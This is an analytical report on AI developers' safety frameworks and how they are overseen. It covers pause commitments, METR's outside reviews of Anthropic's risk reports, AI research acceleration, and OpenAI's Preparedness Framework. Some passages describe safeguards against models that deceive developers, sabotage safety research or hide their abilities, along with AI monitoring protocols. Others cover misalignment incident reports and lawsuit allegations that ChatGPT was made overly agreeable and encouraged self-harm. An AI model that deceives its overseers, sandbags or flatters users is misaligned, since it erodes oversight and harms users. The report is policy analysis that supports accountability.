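| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Fewer companies met the more demanding commitments. All twelve included accountability, but METR's definition requires only an intention to set up oversight. Thresholds were the core of the Seoul promise, yet METR did not find them in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. Only six of the 20 signers had thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42.

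METR counted what the companies wrote, so its count can't establish whether any of them would halt. The count also predates the 2026 versions of at least five frameworks, and some of those versions changed the provisions on halting.

### Who can stop a release

Customers rely on someone at the developer having the authority to block an unsafe release. The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI differ in how much they reveal about who has that authority.

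Google requires approval from "the appropriate governance function" before an external release, and before internal uses that could be dangerous, such as automating AI research. It does not name that function. The governance section is a single paragraph, in which Google describes its internal structure as well established and comprehensive. Outside experts take part "as needed", and Google "may" involve governments and others where appropriate. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says that the new version is an improvement overall, but that the governance section is thin and Google still relies on its own judgement with limited external accountability.

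Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The director reports to the Chief AI Officer. According to a later passage, deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. An internal team periodically reviews Meta's risk management, and the board oversees compliance with product rules and regulations.

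This is more useful to a buyer, who at least knows whom to ask about. But the Chief AI Officer both oversees the evaluations and approves the release, which is a weakness because an executive with that title presumably also wants good models out on time. Meta brings in external experts "where appropriate", so the framework doesn't guarantee that an outsider will examine any particular model. Meta promises to publish a preparedness report with each frontier release, including its reasons for deploying and the access it gave to outside evaluators, so a reader could check whether anyone from outside was involved.

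xAI's framework of June 2026 is the least specific. xAI makes acceptable risk a precondition for public release and assigns "risk owners" to particular risks, but it does not identify who makes the final decision. Nor does it provide for an outside reviewer of releases. The previous version, from December 2025, at least raised the possibility. In it, xAI wrote that it might give vetted outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its safety information, and cited independent assessments of its models' hacking abilities.

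None of the three companies gives an outsider the power to stop a release. This is consistent with their promise in Seoul, which was only to explain outsiders' role. So a customer who reads "we will not deploy unless the risk is acceptable" is relying on the company's own managers to decide what is acceptable.

### Promises that changed

Because companies replace their frameworks, a buyer should compare versions, and old copies are often still online.

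In its earlier framework, which METR quotes, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce its risk, "we will stop development" and take the measures in a table. The 2026 version keeps nearly the same sentence but omits the words about stopping. For critical models, the table now has the heading "Develop with Mitigations" and permits further development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". On a strict reading, Meta would still have to stop if it couldn't reduce the risk enough, but it no longer says so outright, and it decides which levels are acceptable.

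Other changes made the framework stricter. Meta added a category for loss of control over AI systems, and it now acts when a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. The old test was mostly whether the model would "uniquely enable" one. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calls the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". It does not mention the missing promise to stop, although the Seoul signers had agreed to explain such changes publicly.

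*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports on a review for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Meta, had weakened or removed commitments to pause development at dangerous thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts". The institute favours much tighter limits on AI, but anyone can confirm the change in Meta's case by comparing the two texts.

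xAI's revision removed numbers. In December 2025 it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The model also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The MASK limit was very loose, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed. But an outsider with access to Grok could have run MASK and checked. The biology and chemistry questions were xAI's own, so that limit was harder to verify.

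The June 2026 version contains neither figure and refers instead to risk tiers, safety margins and an overall judgement based on all the evidence. The new text is firmer in one respect, because xAI will proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, whereas the old text allowed that a release's benefits might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. Much of the new wording follows the European Union's code of practice for AI models, which may explain the rewrite, though xAI doesn't give a reason for dropping the numbers. A customer could ask xAI what the current limits are and how the latest Grok scored.

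Google's framework also allows its safeguards to vary with what competitors do. When judging whether a release is acceptable, Google may consider whether similarly capable models with weaker safeguards are already public, because its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single decision, but if every developer follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. A buyer also can't tell from Google's framework alone how strict Google will be next year.

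### Google's late model card

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how even a simple check of dates can end in an argument.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it experimental, although the public could use it. Fortune reported in April that Google had not published a model card (its name for a system card). Google told reporters that it had tested the model for safety and would publish the card once the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April and made the model generally available in June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them.

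The card came out three weeks after the public could first use the model and two months before general availability, so both sides had the dates right. The Seoul text doesn't settle whether the card was late. The companies agreed "to publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable uses, but they set no deadline and did not define a release.

 Customers were already sending the model real work during those three weeks, without the document that was supposed to describe its limits.

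The current frameworks would not prevent the same dispute from happening again. Version 3.1 of Google's framework requires it to assess a new frontier model before a general public release, with an exception for small private trials. But the disclosure section covers sharing information with governments and other organisations, and sets no date for a public card. Meta promises its preparedness reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which also sets no specific date. A large customer can require in its contract that the developer provide the system card by the day a new model replaces the one it uses.

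### Compared with ordinary risk management

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the twelve published frameworks using principles like those that industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used to manage rare disasters. It gave each company 65 scores, 780 in total, and published the reasoning behind each one, so a reader who disagrees with a score can look up the passage it is based on.

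One of the main weaknesses it found concerns risk tolerance, meaning how much risk a company is prepared to accept. An engineer might state a tolerance as a maximum yearly probability of an accident that kills a given number of people. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but doesn't specify how likely a disaster would be once safeguards are in place. Google, Meta and xAI all promise to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level without giving a probability. Such probabilities would be very uncertain for AI, and a company could pick one that suited it, but outsiders could at least challenge a stated figure.

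The frameworks were also weak on unknown risks. Developers mostly test for dangers they have already listed, such as help with weapons or hacking, so they could miss others. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario, and it holds workshops with experts to look for new ones. But a risk enters its framework only if it meets four criteria, one of which is that the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta leaves harms that build up gradually to its other safety processes. A hospital worried that its doctors will slowly come to trust a model too much would find little about that in Meta's framework and would have to monitor for it itself.

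## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's outside review

Google, Meta and xAI leave open whether anyone outside the company will examine their reasoning about a model's risks. Anthropic's policy requires it, under certain conditions, to show an outside reviewer nearly all of a risk report and let the reviewer publish a critique. METR, the nonprofit that compared the companies' frameworks, has reviewed several parts of these reports. In November 2026 it also used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. Anthropic had publicly answered that question in August, and by mid-November the answer had changed.

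### What the policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, commits the company to publishing a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

The roadmap sets goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models act as their developers intend). For example, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and for misbehaviour by staff or models. It describes the goals as "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its progress in public. It also keeps old roadmaps online, so anyone can check whether it has lowered a goal.

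Each risk report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. It covers all public models, plus any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. For each threat, Anthropic sets out its evidence and safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report before it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in choosing Anthropic's directors. Anthropic needs approval from the board and the Trust only if its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

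Anthropic may redact the public version of a risk report for legal, commercial, safety, privacy or other reasons. It must disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and Anthropic expects them to object if the public version is misleading. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the full text.

Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a public reader couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The reviewer gets a version with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Those comments should also address the redactions, including whether they hide anything relevant to a disagreement. The reviewer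 may not reveal confidential details such as a model's size or cost, but may otherwise publish what it likes, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct.

Anthropic chooses the reviewer, subject to the Trust's approval. It excludes organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic and individuals with close personal ties to its staff. It also wants reviewers who would not depend entirely on AI companies for their revenue and reputation. The Trust can request a review even when the policy does not require one, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not requested one for the August report.

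### The end of the promise to pause

In earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, ended that unconditional promise. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

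Anthropic's recommendations for the industry can differ widely from its own plans. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that the industry protect model weights at roughly RAND's level 4, against very capable attackers. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on security.

Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It says that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

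Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the catastrophic risks, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither promise would apply if several developers were close together and one had weak safeguards. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too, but it did not commit to doing so.

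The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised changes of this kind, and their objection has some merit. A promise to stop regardless of competitors is informative because keeping it could be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it was tested. Every other developer can also use Anthropic's reasoning to justify continuing. Anthropic itself judges whether its competitors' safeguards are good enough.

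Whether Anthropic was right to give up its promise to pause depends on how others would respond to a pause, which nobody has tested. The promise was valuable if a pause by a leading company would prompt governments or rivals to act, but Anthropic's argument looks stronger if rivals would simply take its customers. A bank choosing a supplier can probably treat the new text as a more realistic forecast of Anthropic's behaviour, but the text gives the bank fewer commitments to hold the company to.

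### The threshold for automated research

AI that speeds up AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner, so Anthropic gave it a separate threshold. In version 3.0, a model would reach that threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again on 8 July.

Under the current definition, Anthropic's models could cross the threshold by being able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A "dramatic acceleration" would also cross it. For that, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

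Anthropic gives an example of the doubling. If the computing power a developer uses and the efficiency of its methods each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold. At twice that rate, the developer would make two years' gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, because they may still have to wait for training runs to finish.

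Under the July revision, Anthropic also would not count the threshold as crossed if AI help, however large, only kept progress steady while other sources of progress dwindled. Anthropic published its reasoning, and the distinction is defensible. But the revision took effect a week before the coverage date of the report in which Anthropic judged itself against the threshold.

### One claim, in public and in private

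In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

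METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was therefore literally true, at least on that indicator, because 1.97 is less than 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A reader of the public sentence might have assumed 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have guessed that Anthropic thought the acceleration might already be above 2.

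The wording mattered because, as long as no model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's policy did not require an outside review of the report, even if the report was heavily redacted. Anthropic invited METR to review it anyway. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also warned publicly that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, so the company was not hiding the general trend.

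METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, almost twelve weeks after the report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it was plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by that date.

METR (2026) had made a similar judgment once before, in its review of the equivalent section of the February report. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone, but that other evidence,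 including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

### METR's access

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks. It cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors".

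Five days after Anthropic's announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was still subject to the older terms. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

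The study of research speed was much deeper. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models to try them itself.

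METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing the data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund METR. This makes METR financially more independent than a SOC 2 auditor, whose client pays for the audit. It still needs AI companies' cooperation to do this kind of work, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them. Its published criticisms of the February and August reports are decent evidence that it has not become lenient.

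The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's authority, because METR lacked a bank supervisor's legal powers to demand records and impose penalties. Anthropic could decline individual requests, although Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected.

### How METR arrived at "about twice"

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the same day as its review. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task, such as fixing a known software bug, has clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. The finding may not extend to open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

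The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed. The index combines many benchmarks into a single score, so researchers can compare old and new models even if the old tests have become too easy. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. For unreleased models, it used the date most Anthropic employees got access. The main estimate is that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

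| METR's analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval in the top row understates the uncertainty. It covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

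METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's progress had also been relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which makes later progress look faster by comparison.

The unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with the release of Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. The internal models make that reading difficult. One model in the August report, "Model 2", appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, and Axios reported that Anthropic did not plan to release it.

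The cause of the acceleration was harder to establish. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if Anthropic made two years' progress in one year, AI supplied almost ten months of the extra year. METR called the estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

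In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day and a half may still wait a week for the result, and the result may be useless.

### Anthropic says it has met the threshold

METR's estimate did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained progress without significant AI help. By the policy's measure, the acceleration would be smaller than METR estimated if Anthropic was unusually slow during part of that period, and larger if AI was already helping.

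Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the assessment alongside the policy and concluded that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already.

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its general pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. The policy allows this, since either observing or expecting the doubling is enough to meet the threshold. The filing came five days after METR's assessment, but the dates alone don't show that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

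Anthropic's wording does not make clear whether it regards any current model as highly capable, because its finding may concern only future models. Outside review is required when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. A customer could ask which models Anthropic now considers highly capable, and whether the next risk report will have a full outside review.

### The argument over redaction

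METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", which seems inconsistent with the promise of narrow redactions. Under the terms METR describes, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

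Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's October review, which METR wrote when Anthropic held a veto, but it redacted a great deal from the November assessment. This is most likely because METR had learned much more by November, so there was more to redact. Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to compare reviews.

Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the decision on X. McCandlish accepted that outsiders would find METR's work harder to check, but said that the missing details had commercial value and could help competitors speed up.

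This argument is reasonable for some of the evidence. For instance, METR saw how much computing power Anthropic devotes to training in different domains. A competitor with those figures could copy the allocation instead of taking months to find a good one by trial and error. If faster AI progress is dangerous, publishing such figures for safety reasons could do harm.

But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's profits, and an outsider can't tell which motive led to a given redaction. The argument also doesn't excuse the wording of the August report, because "roughly two, and possibly more" would probably not have taught a competitor anything about training models.

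The redactions mainly take away readers' ability to disagree with METR. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. An outside statistician can question METR's use of the public index, but not its reading of a chart that only METR and Anthropic have seen. According to Brinsa, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

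The redactions matter most for predictions. METR reported no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A hospital that wants to know how often it will have to retest its AI tools in 2027 would find that analysis more useful than the figure for last year. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them in exchange for the assessment, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

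For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal review team all the redacted text and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. This gives readers a little more help, but the check covers only redacted text. The February report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, yet it relied heavily on internal tests and surveys that Anthropic only summarised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not assess whether leaving out that material was appropriate.

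### How much assurance METR's work provides

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues define their four AI Assurance Levels roughly as follows.

| Level | The auditor's work | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, with limited non-public information | Much of what the company provides |
| 2 | A broader audit that also examines the organisation, with deeper access | That the company is not seriously deceiving the auditor |
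| 3 | Extended access, with enough independent evidence to detect most serious deception | Relatively little |
| 4 | Continuous verification designed to withstand determined deception | Almost nothing |

Brundage and colleagues treat level 1 as roughly the best current practice and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

METR's October review is level 1 at best because the reviewers read one internal document and relied on Anthropic for its facts. The November assessment reaches level 2, but only on research speed. METR examined the company as well as its models, and could compare several kinds of internal records with what staff told it. It found that the private evidence supported a stronger statement than the public one. Someone with only the published report could not have found this.

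METR's review falls short of level 3 because Anthropic supplied the records and could refuse requests. METR did not run the unreleased models, so it could not confirm their scores. If Anthropic had withheld inconvenient results, METR might not have noticed. There is no sign that this happened, but a level 3 audit should be able to detect it. Permanent access could help over time, as METR's staff learn which records ought to exist.

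The level 2 rating applies only to research speed, not to, for example, how Anthropic handles a bank's data or protects its model weights. The levels also describe how sure the auditor can be, and a customer who reads a heavily redacted version can be less sure. Anthropic invited METR to do the review and could presumably end the arrangement, but from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to have independent audits every year.

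## OpenAI's safety frameworks and the disputes over its claims

OpenAI has two safety frameworks in force. The older, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is now in version 2 and sets out how the company handles the most severe risks from its models. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, explains how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union. Outsiders and former employees have disputed several of OpenAI's claims about its safety work. How far each dispute got depended a good deal on how precisely OpenAI had worded the claim.

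### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tests its models for three kinds of ability that could lead to harm on that scale, and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold would make an existing danger significantly worse, while one at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented one.

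| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can produce a biological threat without human help if connected to the right equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
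| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The last threshold is much higher than Anthropic's. Anthropic's models cross its threshold if AI helps double the pace of progress, whereas OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold increase. The two companies measure from different baselines, but a developer could probably be well past Anthropic's threshold without reaching OpenAI's.

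OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches its High capability threshold. For a model that reaches Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, and it has promised to "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient. It also tracks five other abilities but sets no thresholds for them. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

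Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, and the evidence that the safeguard works. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

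OpenAI does not define "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, calls the High standard "super vague" and says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI is more precise about when it may lower its safeguards because a competitor has released a dangerous model with weaker ones. It must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to overall risk. Google's framework also lets the company take competitors' models into account, but an outsider could at least check whether OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the change.

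### Who makes the final decision

The Safety Advisory Group only gives advice. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms, makes all final decisions on releases and may accept any remaining risk. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

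OpenAI promises to record the decisions and reasoning of its safety advisory group, and employees may ask for a summary. It does not promise to tell the public when the chief executive has overruled the group. A customer could therefore read a system card without learning that the group had opposed the model's release.

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team behind this work in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders have no good way to settle the question, since a company can reassign staff and keep the team's name.

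### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

The newer framework covers smaller disasters than the earlier one. In it, OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI sorts models into tiers, and the upper two tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds. It also adds tiers for loss of control, most of which it calls exploratory.

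OpenAI also added harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. It had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Manipulation is back because the framework has to meet legal requirements, but OpenAI has set no working threshold for it and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

The other additions are procedures. OpenAI keeps a plan for responding to safety incidents, and decides at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must publish any material change to the framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. It says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts.

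### What a system card reports

For each major release, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in the three tracked categories and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI also promises to describe the safeguards.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. In its system card, OpenAI treated the model as High for biology and cybersecurity, but not for self-improvement. This was the first model it had treated as High for cybersecurity, and it did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less careful on X, where he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). A bank that read only the post would have thought that tests had shown the model to be High.

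A system card describes a model at launch, so it can't include problems that OpenAI finds later. In September 2026 OpenAI set up a voluntary process for disclosing such problems and published six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the process, and *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covers it. Customers should read OpenAI's reports alongside the card.

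### A change missing from the log

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework came with a list of 12 changes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out on X that the list omitted a change to one of OpenAI's testing commitments. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI had promised to test copies of its models that it had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected examples. Someone who wanted help with a weapon could fine-tune a model on relevant material, which might make it more dangerous than the model OpenAI tested. In version 2, OpenAI mentions fine-tuning as a test method only for models whose weights it plans to release. For other models, it tests a version that almost never refuses requests.

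Anyone can confirm Adler's point by comparing the two documents. None of the change log's 12 entries mentions fine-tuning, although the fourth lists the removal of persuasion. OpenAI does not appear to have answered Adler publicly, and it has not corrected the log. The narrower rule may be reasonable, since few customers can fine-tune OpenAI's best models without its knowledge. Leaving the change out of the log is harder to defend, because a change log is supposed to save readers from comparing the texts.

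### The Midas Project's complaint

Fortune (2026) reported in February that the watchdog group The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The group said GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but OpenAI had apparently released it without the required safeguards against misalignment. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

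OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy. But OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

The wording somewhat supports Midas. In the table of safeguards for a High cyber model, OpenAI lists protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy are in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. OpenAI's reading is possible, but a reader would have had trouble guessing it. Awkwardly, OpenAI also explained the rule only when it released the first model to which the rule applied.

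The two readings may differ little in practice. OpenAI accepts evidence that a model cannot act autonomously as one way to show that misalignment won't lead to severe harm. Midas's reading would have required OpenAI to put that evidence in a Safeguards Report for the advisory group to assess, while OpenAI's own reading allowed it to skip that step.

No authority had ruled on the complaint when Fortune published its article, five days after the model's release. A buyer could ask OpenAI whether any regulator has since taken it up. The ambiguous passage is still in version 2, but since May OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the Californian law. That document does not contain the disputed requirement, so a similar complaint would probably be harder to make today.

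### The first Critical model

In version 2 of its framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model then in development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical threshold, but it was still linking to version 2. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

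The update did not come before the first Critical model, and the public dates leave little room to dispute this. The lapse is less serious because OpenAI had said it expected the update but never promised it.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements, while some training and testing continued under stricter controls. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold.

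OpenAI could argue that it had specified adequate safeguards by then and was free to continue. The framework does not require it to publish the specification or show it to anyone outside the company. OpenAI did publish some details. If its monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work used. Accepting these burdens suggests that OpenAI took the threshold seriously, even if it did not follow the framework's text exactly.

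### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They filed eight coordinated lawsuits in their own state courts, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves or others.

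The states allege that OpenAI misled consumers by presenting ChatGPT as safe and failing to disclose known risks. They want civil penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

OpenAI answered that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system could be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. It also reports that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that OpenAI already faced dozens of private lawsuits and suits from Florida and British Columbia.

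The suits were less than two months old in early December, and such cases often take years. For now, the public evidence is mostly the states' own filings and statements, so a buyer should treat the accusations as unproven.

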